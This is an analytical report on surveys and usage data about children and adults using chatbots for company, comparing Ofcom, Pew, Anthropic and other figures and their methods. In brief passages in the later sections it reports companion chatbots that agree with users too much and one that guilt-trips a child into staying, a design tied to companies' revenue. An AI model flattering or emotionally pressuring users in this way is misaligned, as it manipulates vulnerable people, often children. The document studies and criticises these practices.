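Some of that difference must come from the definitions. Teenagers counted if they had asked an ordinary chatbot to behave like a person, whereas the adults' term, "AI-generated characters", suggests ready-made ones. An adult who rehearsed a job interview with ChatGPT might not have thought of it as a character. But the gap is large enough that teenagers probably do play-act with chatbots more than adults do, though this is weak evidence about which group is lonelier.

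### How much of a difference could be chance

The children's 9% comes from about 1,620 chatbot users, which is 81% of the 2,004 children in the sample (treating them all as internet users). For a simple random sample, in which every child has the same chance of selection, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.09 × 0.91 ÷ 1,620) = 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points.

The range for the children's 9% is roughly 7.6% to 10.4%. If the adults' 12% is also a share of users, it is based on about 1,330 people and has a margin of error of 1.7 points. The three-point difference between children and adults would then have a margin of error of 2.2 points, so it would be unlikely to be due to chance.

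Weighting makes these margins wider. Survey researchers count people from under-represented groups more heavily so that the sample's make-up matches the population's. The results then depend more on some people's answers than on others', which makes the sample effectively smaller. A standard estimate of its effective size is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights.

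If half of the 1,620 children had a weight of 0.5 and the other half a weight of 1.5, the sample would be about as precise as an unweighted sample of 1,300, and the margin on the 9% would grow from 1.4 points to 1.6. If the weights were uneven enough to halve the effective size of both samples, the margin on the three-point difference would be 3.2 points, so chance could explain it. Not knowing what the 12% is a share of is a much bigger problem than sampling error. If it is a share of all adults, the difference between adult and child users is ten points, which is too large for chance to be a plausible explanation under any ordinary weighting.

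The formula leaves out an error that online panels introduce. Panel members volunteer to answer surveys, so they may be more comfortable with new technology than other people of the same age, sex and region. If 9% of children on a panel sought company from chatbots, compared with 6% of all children, surveying ten times as many panel members would still give a figure of about 9%.

This bias would not necessarily cancel out in a comparison, even if both groups came from panels, because adults join a panel themselves, while children usually come in through a parent who joined. A keen parent may have a child who is no keener than average, or may have strict rules about chatbots.

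The adult sample left out Northern Ireland, but this matters little by comparison. Even if adults there were twice as likely as those in Great Britain to chat with characters, including them would raise the 12% figure by less than half a percentage point.

### What people will admit to

Children often start Ofcom's surveys with a parent present, or at least involved. Ofcom's (2025) questionnaire for its November online safety tracker opens with thanks to parents for taking part in research "about your child's experiences online", and the survey goes ahead only if the parent and the child both agree.

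Ofcom's *Understanding children's experiences of using online communities*, a questionnaire for 13- to 17-year-olds, also addresses the parent first. Ofcom explains that it wants to hear from the children themselves, and that either parent or child can stop at any point. If they close the survey, the link takes them back to the beginning, so a parent who clicked it later would probably not find the child's answers. But a 13-year-old may not realise that, and a parent sitting nearby could still see the answers as the child enters them.

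The 2026 survey also included parents, so some children probably answered where a parent could see. This would probably affect "company or someone to talk to" more than "schoolwork", the answer most parents would prefer. As an illustration, if a quarter of the children who had sought company did not report it, the true figure would be 12% of users instead of 9%, and the apparent gap between children and adults would disappear.

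Surveying children away from home also has drawbacks. In late 2025 Ofcom tried surveying children in primary schools about harmful content, using that setting to protect younger children while they answered. It got responses from 190 pupils in 11 schools, with more than half the pupils in a single year group, partly because it struggled to get parents' consent. Children surveyed this way might answer more candidly, but such a sample could not represent the country.

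Adults have their own reasons not to report using chatbots for companionship. One of Ofcom's interviewees, whom Carrigan quotes, had asked ChatGPT how to answer a message from an ex-boyfriend, but quickly added that they didn't fully trust its replies and wouldn't put them above advice from a person. That may be accurate, but people also tend to talk this way about a habit they expect others to find a bit sad, and someone with that worry might leave "companionship" blank on a form.

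Embarrassment aside, many people don't think of a personal conversation as companionship. Nominet, which runs the registry of .uk web addresses, paid the polling company Opinium to survey 2,018 UK children aged 8 to 17 in November 2025. Opinium weighted the results to match the population, according to Nominet's *About the research*. In Nominet's *AI and young people’s Everyday lives*, 17% of the children used AI for advice or support with personal issues, 14% to talk about things they couldn't discuss with anyone else, and 12% for friendship or companionship. At least 5% of the children therefore used AI for personal advice or support without saying they used it for friendship or companionship, even if everyone in the 12% also used it for advice or support.

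The same calculation for American adults, using Pew Research Center's 10% and 4%, gives at least 6%. Both groups therefore seem to have personal conversations with chatbots that a question about companionship would miss. There's no good reason to think such a question misses many more children than adults, or the reverse.

### Which statements hold up

Ofcom's November surveys support its headline that a larger share of children than of adults had used a chatbot. Small minorities of both groups use AI for company or conversation, and Ofcom found no clear difference between the groups on its most comparable questions.

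Nobody has measured adult companionship use well, but most people in the UK who turn to chatbots for company are almost certainly adults. Adults outnumber 8- to 17-year-olds by roughly seven to one, so children would be the majority only if fewer than about 1% of adults used chatbots this way. A rate that low would be surprising, given that up to 6.5% of adults use AI for conversation and some of Ofcom's interviewees plainly wanted company.

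The difference between 12% of adults and 9% of children is not enough on its own to show that adults are more likely to seek companionship from chatbots. Teenagers' role play doesn't show that children are more likely to, either. The coverage of the November surveys doesn't include figures for how often adults or children go to a chatbot for company, so it can't be used to show which group relies on chatbots more heavily.

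## Why people turn to a chatbot for company

Ofcom's November survey recorded what children use chatbots for, which doesn't show why they use them. A girl could tick "for company or someone to talk to" because her friends have gone to bed or because they have stopped speaking to her, though only the second reason would be much cause for worry.

A chatbot can appear attentive, adapt to earlier conversations and offer reassurance, according to Children of the Digital Age's account of Ofcom's discussion paper *Artificial Intimacy*. The account describes these traits when discussing risk, but they are also fairly obvious reasons to enjoy talking to a chatbot.

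Four studies of young people in the UK get closer to motives:

- For OnSide's *Generation Isolation* (2025), a youth charity's annual study, the polling company YouGov helped to survey 5,035 people aged 11 to 18 in England. Thirty-nine per cent had turned to AI chatbots for advice, support or company, including 12% who wanted "company or someone to talk to".
- Internet Matters' *Me, myself and AI* (2025), by an online safety organisation, uses a survey of 1,000 UK children aged 9 to 17 from April and May 2025. The children who used chatbots answered questions about whether they did so because they had no one else to speak to, and whether it felt like talking to a friend.
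- Muldoon and Mullally (2025), in *Me, myself and AI*, a report for the Autonomy Institute that happens to have the same title, surveyed 1,160 UK adults aged 18 to 24 about AI companions. They published it in December 2025.
- Bangor University's *New report shines a light on how teenagers are using AI companions*, from January 2026, describes a survey of 1,009 users aged 13 to 18. The researchers counted ChatGPT as a companion if a teenager used it as one, and asked whether such systems can think, understand or feel.

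Apart from some 18-year-olds, the only adults in these studies were Muldoon and Mullally's participants, who were all 24 or younger. There is much less evidence on why people over 24 seek company from a chatbot.

### Speed and constant availability

The most common reason young people gave OnSide for using AI instead of a person was that it was quicker. The first, second, third and fifth figures in the table come from CafeMom's *Teens Turn to Chatbots as They Find It Easier*. The others come from Harrison Dupré's *A Startling Proportion of Teens Now Prefer Talking to AI*, which also reports that curiosity ranked highly.

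| Reason for using AI instead of a person | Share |
|---|---|
| It is quicker | 51% |
| It is fun | 35% |
| It is easier than talking to a real person | 19% |
| Anonymity | 13% |
| Embarrassed or awkward talking to an adult | 9% |
| Nobody else to talk to | 6% |
| Trust AI more than people | 6% |

These are probably shares of the 39% who had turned to AI. Gizmodo's *An Alarming Number of Teens Say They Turn To AI For Company* and AFP's *English youngsters turn to AI for advice* (2025) both give the 19% as a share of those who use AI this way, while Harrison Dupré treats it as a share of all teenagers. The first reading makes more sense, because people who have never turned to AI can't give a reason for doing so. If it is right, about 7% of all 11- to 18-year-olds in England (19% of 39%) find AI easier to talk to than a person. They don't necessarily prefer it, although Harrison Dupré's headline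 suggests they do.

A bigger problem is that the reasons cover advice and support as well as company. The 12% who wanted company are only about 31% of the 39%, and the 51% who chose speed could all be among the other 69%, who wanted something else.

Someone who wants company at two in the morning cares more about getting a reply at all than about getting it quickly, though speed helps a boy who needs to know what to text back to a friend. The evidence that availability attracts people is also better than the evidence for speed. The teenagers in the Bangor University survey found round-the-clock access a significant attraction. When the suicide prevention charity Samaritans asked a panel of people with lived experience why people use chatbots for mental health support, they also said that chatbots are always available, according to the charity's *AI Chatbots Policy Briefing*.

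In the Bangor survey, 44% of the teenagers found conversations with AI less satisfying than those with real-life friends, 32% found them more satisfying and 24% found them about the same. The most likely reason the 44% still use AI companions is that friends are not always free.

Constant availability can't be the whole explanation, though, because every user has it and only 9% of child users told Ofcom they had sought company. It must matter more to some children, presumably those who spend a lot of time alone with a phone. Many young people in England do. CafeMom reports that in OnSide's survey, 48% spent most of their spare time in their bedrooms and more than three quarters spent most of their free time on screens.

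Muldoon and Mullally also put availability first when they explain the rise of AI companions among young adults. They describe these companions as a presence that does not "judge, tire, or withdraw". Availability probably also mattered to the remote worker Ofcom interviewed, who had only a dog for company.

### Privacy and freedom from judgement

People may also tell a chatbot things because they expect no consequences. Teenagers in the Bangor University survey valued expressing themselves without fear of criticism or social repercussions, and saw AI as a safe place for thoughts they might not share with their peers. Fifty-two per cent had confided in an AI companion about something important or serious at least once. Another 44% said they would never choose an AI over a real person for a serious matter.

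Most of these teenagers seem to think that the chatbot understands what they tell it. In the same survey, 56% believed that AI systems used for companionship can think or understand, while 77% believed that they cannot feel. At least 33% must hold both views (56 + 77 − 100), which together make a chatbot convenient to confide in. A boy who admits to ChatGPT that he has been horrible to his brother may feel understood without worrying that he has shocked or hurt anyone.

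Andrew McStay, who directs the Bangor lab that produced the report, argues that this apparent understanding helps explain why teenagers trust AI advice and disclose personal information. He may well be right, but the survey took place only once, so the trust and disclosure could have come first. A girl might tell a chatbot about a row because nobody was awake to talk to, get a sensible reply, and only then decide that it understands people.

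OnSide's figures suggest that privacy is a less common motive than speed or fun. Thirteen per cent of young people chose anonymity as a reason and 9% chose embarrassment or awkwardness with adults, so at most 22% chose either, and fewer if some chose both. Some of the 19% who found AI easier to talk to may also have wanted to avoid being judged, or they may just have meant that typing takes less effort.

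Chatbots are less private than they seem. Harrison Dupré writes that AI companies often collect what users type to personalise their products and train their models. Muldoon and Mullally cite a Mozilla Foundation review of eleven companion apps, which found that over 90% sold user data to third parties. But a teenager's motive depends on what the teenager believes. Most of them dread a classmate or a parent finding out, and may not think about what the company collects.

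Muldoon and Mullally found that half of 18- to 24-year-olds were comfortable discussing their mental health with "a confidential AI companion". Because the question included the word "confidential", the answers show what people would accept if they could rely on confidentiality. Two in five had used an AI companion for emotional advice or therapeutic support, but only one in four trusted their companion "completely" or "quite a bit", so some young adults evidently confide in a companion without trusting it much.

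### Having nobody else to talk to

Chatbots are a last resort for some children with no friends, but probably not for most who turn to them for company, although news reports often present them that way.

Reports of OnSide's survey differ on how many young people had nobody else. Harrison Dupré gives 6%, while AFP gives one in ten of those seeking out AI. Even AFP's higher figure amounts to 3.9% of all young people (10% of 39%), while 12% wanted company. So at least two thirds of those who wanted company did not give a lack of other people as a reason, though some may have been too embarrassed to admit it.

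Internet Matters found that 12% of the children who used chatbots said they talked to them because they had no one else to speak to. Since 64% of children used chatbots, that is 7.7% of all 9- to 17-year-olds, about twice AFP's figure for ages 11 to 18.

Part of the gap may come from how children understand "no one else to speak to", which can mean that they never have anyone to talk to or that nobody is available at that moment. Harry, the 13-year-old who talked to ChatGPT when his friends didn't want to talk, could truthfully have agreed with the statement.

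The results for vulnerable children are the clearest sign that isolation matters. Internet Matters uses the term for children who have an education, health and care plan, receive support for special educational needs, or have a physical or mental health condition that requires professional help. Among those who used chatbots, 23% said they had no one else to speak to, nearly double the figure for all child users. Half said chatting with a chatbot felt like talking to a friend, compared with 35% of all child users. Sixteen per cent of vulnerable children used chatbots because they wanted a friend.

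Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. If one in five of the roughly 640 child users was vulnerable, the 23% would have a margin of error of about seven points either way. The equivalent figure for the other children would be about 9%:

(12 − 0.2 × 23) ÷ 0.8 = 9.25

On the same assumption, though, around six in ten of the children who said they had no one else would not be vulnerable, because there are many more non-vulnerable children overall. A school that looked out only for pupils with special educational needs would miss most of the children who gave this answer.

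Internet Matters' definition does not measure friendlessness either. A child with a speech difficulty might have plenty of friends but find some conversations with them exhausting, and like a chatbot because it lets the child take as long as they need to compose a sentence.

Among adults, choosing a chatbot over someone who is available seems rare. In a survey of 750 people in the UK, reported by the Bennett School (2025) at the University of Cambridge, one in 50 (about 15 people) had chosen to spend time with an AI companion over a real person. Nearly one in 20 relied on AI for emotional support, and about one in five had at least once taken relationship or dating advice from a chatbot over advice from a therapist or a trusted friend. People in this last group had someone else they could ask, or had already asked them.

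### Curiosity and fun

Many children talk to chatbots for fun, which was the second most common reason in OnSide's survey, at 35%. Internet Matters lists boredom and wanting to discuss topics that interest them among children's reasons. Bangor's researchers concluded that most teenagers use AI companions pragmatically, for things like advice, curiosity and entertainment, while a significant minority confide in them about serious matters.

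In a survey of 1,060 US teenagers, Robb, a researcher at the children's media organisation Common Sense Media, found that the main reasons for using AI companions were entertainment and curiosity. Other reasons included that companions are always available, do not judge, and are easier to talk to than real people.

Fun and company overlap more than they seem to as reasons for using a chatbot. People mostly like their friends because they have a good time with them, and a child who laughs at a chatbot's jokes for an hour is getting some of what a friend would provide. When a questionnaire lists "fun" and "company" as separate answers, the child has to decide which word describes that hour.

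Curiosity is different because it wears off, so it can explain why someone tries an AI companion but not why they still talk to it every night six months later. The figures for young adults seem consistent with many people trying the product out of curiosity. Muldoon and Mullally found that four in five 18- to 24-year-olds had interacted with an AI companion and that roughly half of those were regular users, which leaves about 40% of the age group who had tried one without making it a habit. The true share may be lower, because Muldoon and Mullally, like the Oxford researchers, recruited through Prolific.

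### From a task to a personal conversation

Some people may turn to a chatbot for company without having planned to, because they open it for a practical task and the conversation turns personal. Children of the Digital Age gives the invented example of a pupil who starts with a maths problem and moves on to a lost friendship. The group points out that a chatbot, unlike a textbook, can respond to a child's own circumstances, so a tool that a school recommended for homework can become a source of reassurance.

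Carrigan proposes, as a hypothesis, a longer version of this drift, in which people go from practical use to conversation, then companionship and finally dependence. Carrigan expects each step to become more common as models improve, companies optimise them for engagement, and people grow lonelier and more anxious about the future.

Children may start using chatbots for practical tasks and drift into using them for company. Most children who use chatbots ask them questions or do schoolwork with them, so a child who wants to talk usually has the program open already. Drift would also explain why children seek friendship from products that, as Internet Matters notes, companies didn't build for that. In its survey, 23% of child users had asked a chatbot for advice, on anything from what to wear to mental health. Some had used one to practise a conversation they wanted to have with friends, which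 is both a task and a personal matter.

Most children who regularly use chatbots do not use them for company, or don't see it that way. Even if every child who told Ofcom they had sought company from a chatbot was a weekly user, about 89% of weekly users had not reported doing so. Many weekly users may have started only recently, so the share who seek company could still rise.

Some people use a chatbot for both homework and company, but this doesn't show that one led to the other. So many children use chatbots for homework that most of those who seek company from one would do both even if the two were unrelated. To test Carrigan's idea, researchers would need dated records of the same people's conversations, starting from their first use. They could then see whether practical questions usually came first, and whether people who asked more of them were more likely to start talking about themselves.

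### Memory, warmth and agreement

Muldoon and Mullally describe AI companions with human-like avatars, customisable personalities and long-term memory. Replika's makers advertise "the AI companion who cares", and Nomi's makers promise "an AI Companion with Memory and a Soul". These companies often let people start for free and charge for extra features, such as intimate or sexual conversation, so they have a financial reason to make the relationship last.

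Memory is probably the main reason a chatbot feels like company. If a girl mentions on Monday that she has a driving test and the chatbot asks on Thursday how it went, it feels like talking to a friend. Without memory, she would have to introduce herself every time. Harry was annoyed when ChatGPT kept repeating itself, which suggests that the appeal fades quickly when memory fails, although this is only one boy's experience.

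It is less certain that people turn to chatbots for agreement. In a June 2026 poll of AI companion users by Imagining the Digital Future (2026), a research centre at Elon University in the United States, many reported comfort, confidence, motivation and good advice, but more than a third said that their bot agreed with them too much. They may like being agreed with more than they admit, or they may put up with it for the comfort. The results fit either explanation, and because the poll covers only people who use companions, it leaves out anyone who found the flattery unbearable and stopped.

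Design may matter more for keeping people than for attracting them. Children of the Digital Age gives the example of a chatbot that makes a child feel guilty about leaving for dinner. This can prolong a conversation, but the child must already have started it. Surveys are also poor at measuring the effect of design, because few people would say that they talk to a chatbot because its maker gave it a warm tone, even if they would have stopped after a day without one. A company could measure the effect by giving randomly chosen users a version with memory or a warmer tone and checking whether more of them came back for personal conversation than other users did.

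Harry found company in ChatGPT, so companion features are not essential. Design may still matter, though, because general-purpose chatbots can also be friendly and remember things.

### Whether loneliness is the cause

Commentators most often cite loneliness as the reason. The Independent's *Experts issue warning over people forming ‘emotional bonds’ with AI chatbots* reports that 25.9 million UK adults, almost half, feel lonely and that one in ten do so often or always. It describes it as unsurprising that people look for companionship elsewhere. The Bennett School article cites a lower official estimate of chronic loneliness, 7.1% of adults, or 3.8 million people, in 2023.

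Loneliness is far more common than using AI for company, so loneliness alone can't be enough to make someone turn to a chatbot. Roughly 3.5 million UK adults (6.5%) used AI for conversation. Even if all of them were lonely, more than 22 million other lonely adults did not use it that way. They may phone a relative or watch television instead, or may never have thought of using a chatbot.

Loneliness could still make people more likely to seek company from a chatbot, but the age pattern doesn't establish this. People aged 16 to 29 are nearly four times as likely to be chronically lonely as those aged 70 and over, and younger adults also have more personal conversations with chatbots. However, younger adults use chatbots more for everything, and the loneliness and chatbot figures come from separate surveys of different people, so they can't show whether the lonely young adults are the ones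 talking to chatbots.

Even a survey that asked the same people about loneliness and chatbot use would leave three possible explanations for any link between them. Lonely people might turn to chatbots. People who talk to chatbots might see less of their friends and become lonely. Or something else, such as a long illness, might lead to both.

An invented example shows how an outside cause can mislead. Suppose 200 of 1,000 teenagers are at home with a long illness. Of these, 50% are lonely, and 20% use a chatbot for company, whether lonely or not. Of the other 800, 10% are lonely, and 5% use a chatbot for company, again whether lonely or not.

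| | Number of teenagers | Use a chatbot for company | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely | 180 | 24 | 13% |
| Not lonely | 820 | 56 | 7% |

A survey of these teenagers would find that the lonely ones were about twice as likely to seek company from a chatbot, even though loneliness had no effect on whether any of them did so. Researchers could discover this by comparing lonely teenagers with those who weren't lonely, separately among the ill and the healthy, but only if they had asked about illness. The Internet Matters result for vulnerable children has the same problem. Their health or learning needs might make them lonely, might make chatbots more useful to them, or both.

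Muldoon and Mullally cite some studies that link intensive use of AI companions to more loneliness, some that find lonely or depressed users are especially prone to intensive use, and others that find companions reduce loneliness. These findings don't necessarily conflict. A lonely student could feel better during each conversation, go out less as a result, and be lonelier by the end of term. Muldoon and Mullally suggest a similar cycle, in which heavy reliance reinforces the isolation that led someone to the app.

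In the Bangor University survey, only 7% of teenagers said AI companions were replacing some of their human friendships, while 26% said they were helping them make more friends and 67% said they were having no effect at all. People don't always know why they see less of their friends, and teenagers who had few friends to begin with have few to lose. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that using chatbots for companionship usually results from isolation or leads to it.

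In a study described by Fortune (2026), students who texted a chatbot daily became no less lonely. Experiments like this can test whether using a chatbot changes loneliness, but they don't show why people turn to one. People may do so because they are lonely, even if it doesn't help.

To learn whether loneliness comes first, researchers would have to measure it before people start seeking company from a chatbot, then follow the same people for months or years. OnSide's *Generation Isolation* (2026), based on 3,944 people aged 11 to 18, is an annual survey that questions different teenagers each year. Such surveys can show whether loneliness and chatbot use are both rising, but not which came first for any one teenager.

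## Why other surveys and usage records give different numbers

Pew Research Center found that 4% of American adults use chatbots for companionship, while OnSide found that 39% of young people in England had turned to them for advice, support or company. In one company's usage records, companionship makes up less than 1% of conversations. Differences between countries and age groups explain part of this spread, but much of it comes from how researchers word the question, what period they ask about and whether they calculate percentages of chatbot users or of everyone.

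One of the higher figures comes from a Censuswide poll for the phone company Vodafone. The Star's *Third of children who use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the poll covered 1,000 UK children aged 11 to 16, of whom 81% used chatbots. Of those who had used one, 31% agreed that they would describe it as like a friend.

*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, found that 12% had used chatbots for emotional support or advice. *Talking to machines*, a survey of 1,950 children in Australia by the country's online safety regulator, eSafety, found that 8% had used an AI companion.

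According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, 33% of UK adults had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year. The institute is part of the UK government and tests advanced AI systems.

*What UK Teenagers think in 2026* (Forrest, 2026) reports on a Survation poll of 2,087 UK teenagers, which found that 60% currently use generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Among those users, 46% use it for entertainment and 43% to research hobbies and interests. The write-up gives no figure for companionship, so the poll is useful here mainly as a measure of overall use.

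| Source | Fieldwork | Who | Question | Base | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom's November survey, in Children of the Digital Age | Aug–Sept 2026 | UK, 8–17 | Uses chatbots for company or someone to talk to | Chatbot users | 9% |
| Ofcom, May report | From Nov 2025 | UK, 8–17 | Has used AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend" | AI users | 11% |
| eSafety | Feb–March 2026 | Australia, 10–17 | Has used an AI companion | All children | 8% |
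| McClain and colleagues | Sept–Oct 2025 | US, 13–17 | Has ever used chatbots to "get emotional support or advice" | All teenagers | 12% |
| McClain and colleagues | Sept–Oct 2025 | US, 13–17 | Has ever used chatbots for "casual conversation" | All teenagers | 16% |
| Vodafone's poll, in The Star | Oct 2025–Feb 2026 | UK, 11–16 | Would describe a chatbot as like a friend | Chatbot users | 31% |
| AI Security Institute | Published 2025 | UK adults | Has used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year | All adults surveyed | 33% |
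| Survation's poll, in Forrest | July 2026 | UK, 13–18 | Currently uses generative AI | All teenagers | 60% |

### Agreeing with a statement or choosing a purpose

Vodafone's 31% and Ofcom's 9% are both shares of UK children who use chatbots, but Ofcom asked what the children used them for, while Vodafone's pollsters asked whether chatbots were like a friend. A girl who only asks ChatGPT about chemistry could say yes because its replies are patient and cheerful. In the Vodafone poll, 37% said chatbots' consistently friendly tone was a major reason for using them.

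People also tend to agree with statements an interviewer puts to them, especially about things they have never thought about. Still, the 31% is probably a fair result for the question the pollsters asked, because Internet Matters got 35% when it asked child users whether chatting with a chatbot felt like talking to a friend. As shares of all children, the two results are even closer, at about 25% and 22%.

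Children will report using a chatbot for company only if they think of the conversation that way, so the format of the question affects how many do. McClain and colleagues asked teenagers about eight uses, with a yes or no answer for each. This usually produces more yeses than asking people to tick all that apply, because someone scanning a list may tick "schoolwork" and move on.

Asking people for a single main reason gives an even lower figure. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of Character.AI users, 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots. Of the others, 46.8% used companionship-related terms when they described their relationship with the chatbot in their own words. Together, the two groups make up about 53% of participants.

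Some participants also shared their chat histories. Among those who had not given companionship as their main reason, 47.8% had at least one companion-like conversation. The proportions would presumably be lower among people who mostly use ChatGPT for work, but asking for a main reason would similarly miss some companion-like use.

### Ever, recently or every week

Pew's question about teenagers covers any past use, the AI Security Institute's covers a year, and Ofcom's 9% is a share of children who had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Pew would count a boy who told a chatbot about a break-up two years ago and not since, but the institute would not. The difference is probably modest for now, because few teenagers have been using chatbots for long, but it will grow as more of them try chatbots and then stop using them.

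How often people do it makes a much bigger difference. The AI Security Institute's 33% falls to 8% for weekly use and 4% for daily use. The 8% may already include the daily users, so between 8% and 12% used AI this way at least once a week. At least 21% of the adults surveyed, or nearly two thirds of the 33%, did so less often.

The word "currently" in Survation's question may help to explain why its 60% is so far below Ofcom's 81%. A girl who used ChatGPT to revise for her exams in May might well say in July, when Survation ran its survey, that she doesn't currently use it. The gap is far too large to be due to chance in samples of around 2,000. Survation's teenagers were also older on average, which should have raised its figure, and they answered only weeks before Ofcom's survey began.

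### Advice, support and company together

The institute's 33% comes from a question that combined three uses. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), the underlying study, lists them as companionship, social interaction and emotional support. Someone who asked ChatGPT how to cope with a difficult boss could be counted, even if they wouldn't describe the chatbot as a companion.

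Pew's figures for teenagers show roughly how much a result can rise when one question covers two purposes. Pew asked about each purpose separately and got 12% for emotional support and 16% for casual conversation. A single question covering both would have produced at least 16%, if everyone who sought support also chatted casually, and at most 28%, if nobody did both. OnSide's 39% also combined several purposes and included only 12% who wanted company.

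Joint questions are useful because people find it hard to separate comfort from company, and a question about "emotional purposes" will include conversations that a narrower question would miss. But the 33% figure doesn't measure how many adults wanted a companion.

Kirk and colleagues also asked those who had used AI in these ways which products they used. Sixty-eight per cent had used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT, and 5% had used a product designed for companionship. Because only 33% of the adults surveyed had used AI in these ways, that 5% is under 2% of the full sample, whereas Enock and Margetts found that 20% of their sample had tried an AI companion. Both results can be right, because someone who spent ten minutes talking to a character on Character.AI has tried a companion app but may not think of it as social interaction. The Oxford question also covered use at any time in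 the past.

### Users or everyone

McClain and colleagues asked only the 64% of teenagers who used chatbots what they used them for, and 18% of those users had sought emotional support or advice. That is about 12% of all teenagers (0.64 × 0.18 = 0.115), the figure Pew reported. For casual conversation, the figures are 25% of users and 16% of all teenagers. A journalist could accurately report Pew's result on emotional support as nearly one in five or about one in eight, as long as it was clear whether the figure referred to chatbot users or all teenagers.

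Pew's 12% is a share of everyone surveyed, while Ofcom's 9% is a share of users. The gap is wider when both use the same base. Among users, Pew found 18% and Ofcom 9%, and among everyone surveyed, Pew found 12% and Ofcom 7%. Some of that gap must come from age, since Pew left out children under 13, and some from Pew's broader question.

Whether a percentage is based on everyone or only on chatbot users matters less as more people use chatbots. When 64% of a group are users, counting only users raises the percentage by more than half. At the 81% Ofcom found among children, the increase is less than a quarter.

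### Who took part

The AI Security Institute describes its 2,028 adults as representative of the census, meaning they matched the population on characteristics such as age. But they were about to take part in a month-long trial of talking to an AI every weekday, and people who dislike chatbots are unlikely to volunteer for that. Kirk and colleagues found that heavy AI users were 11 times as likely as others to have sought company or support from AI, so even a moderately higher share of heavy users in the sample would raise the 33% figure.

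Use also varies by age, which an overall average doesn't show. Pew Research Center found that one in ten American adults had used chatbots for emotional support, compared with one in five of those under 30.

Parents may have influenced teenagers' answers to Pew, as they may have influenced children's answers to Ofcom. Pew recruited its teenagers through their parents. Only 18% of those parents would be okay with their child using a chatbot for emotional support or advice, while 58% would not. Some parents also don't know that their child uses chatbots, since 51% said their child did, compared with 64% of the teenagers.

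### Records of real conversations

Companies can check what people type instead of surveying them, which gives much smaller percentages. In OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT, 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection and 0.4% involved games or role play, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*. At 2.5 billion messages a day, 1.9% is still more than 47 million messages.

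The choice of categories also changes the results. In OpenAI's own summary, *How people are using ChatGPT*, 11% of use counts as "Expressing", which usually involves personal reflection, exploration and play. That is nearly five times the combined share of the two narrower topics. Neither grouping isolates companionship, since someone who wants help wording a text to an ex-husband is dealing with a relationship but may not want company.

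Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, studied companionship specifically in *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025). Its researchers started with about 4.5 million conversations and removed those in which people were producing content such as stories or blog posts. An automated tool then picked out "affective" conversations, meaning personal exchanges that people began for emotional or psychological reasons. Role play counted only if the user sent at least four messages.

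This left 131,484 conversations, or 2.9% of the total. Most were about advice or coaching. Companionship and role play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations, and romantic or sexual role play less than 0.1%. Claude is open only to adults, people mostly use it for work, and Anthropic trains it to discourage sexual role play, so the figures would probably be much higher for an app like Character.AI.

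Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reported a larger figure. It sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, filtered them for unique users, and found that people sought personal guidance in about 6% of the remaining 639,000. This doesn't mean that emotional use doubled from 2.9%, because the new category includes anyone asking what they should do in their own life, such as whether to take a job or how to pay off a debt, and excludes anyone who only wanted to chat. Relationships were the main topic of 12% of the guidance conversations, or about 0.7% of the 639,000.

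### How one user in ten becomes one message in a hundred

A survey counts people, whereas these records count messages or conversations. Suppose that 100 people each send a chatbot 50 messages a week, and that ten of them sometimes use it for company. If those ten spend a tenth of their messages on company, they send 50 such messages between them, out of a total of 5,000. A survey would find that 10% of users seek company, while the company's records would show that it makes up 1% of messages:

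0.10 of users × 0.10 of their messages = 0.01 of all messages

This calculation assumes that everyone sends the same number of messages. If the ten people were heavy users who each sent 150 messages, a fifth of them for company, those 300 messages would make up 5% of the 6,000. You can't tell from the records alone whether many people use chatbots for company occasionally or a few do so for hours. Anthropic did not analyse its 2025 data by user, so its figure of less than 0.5% is compatible with either.

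The 0.5% figure is also compatible with a survey result like Ofcom's. If one in ten Claude users sought company, and they each had as many conversations as other users, fewer than one in 20 of their conversations would be for company.

Counting conversations instead of messages also changes the numbers. A two-hour talk may contain 200 messages but counts as one conversation, the same as a request for a recipe. Anthropic's researchers noticed that long counselling or coaching conversations occasionally turned into companionship, even though the person had come for something else.

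The bigger weakness of these records is that the text often doesn't show why someone is typing. Harry, the 13-year-old who talked to ChatGPT when his friends were busy, asked it obscure questions and played games with it. Software sorting his messages by topic would probably file most of them under general knowledge or games, even though he was using it for company. The records can also be incomplete. *Children of the Digital Age* describes a study in which researchers could see what young people typed but not the replies.

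Even so, conversation records are far better evidence of what people mostly use chatbots for than forum posts are, because people post about falling in love with a chatbot but rarely about converting ounces to grams. A Harvard Business Review article ranked "Therapy and Companionship" as the top use of generative AI, based on an analysis of forums such as Reddit and Quora. *ChatGPT really does offer mundane*, a blog post that uses the ChatGPT message data, rejects that ranking and cites the 1.9% figure.

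### Visits to companion sites

*Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues, 2025) used web traffic to estimate that AI companion platforms receive between 46 million and 91 million visits a month from the UK. The data covered 110 platforms from January to March 2025 and came mostly from the web analytics company SimilarWeb.

Most of those visits are to general-purpose chatbots. Seven of the 110 platforms were products of this kind, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and the researchers multiplied their traffic by an estimate of the share that was companion-like, which ranged from 3.4% to 39.8%. The lower figure comes from Anthropic's 2025 study. The upper one comes from an OpenAI experiment in which about 327 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for a month, with no set topic. People who have to talk to a chatbot every day for a study may well make more small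 talk than they otherwise would.

The upper figure is also reported inconsistently. Qian and colleagues give 39.8% both as the total for emotional support, casual conversation and role play, and as the share for casual conversation alone. Emotional support was 17.3% and role play about 7%, so if casual conversation was 39.8%, the total would be about 64%.

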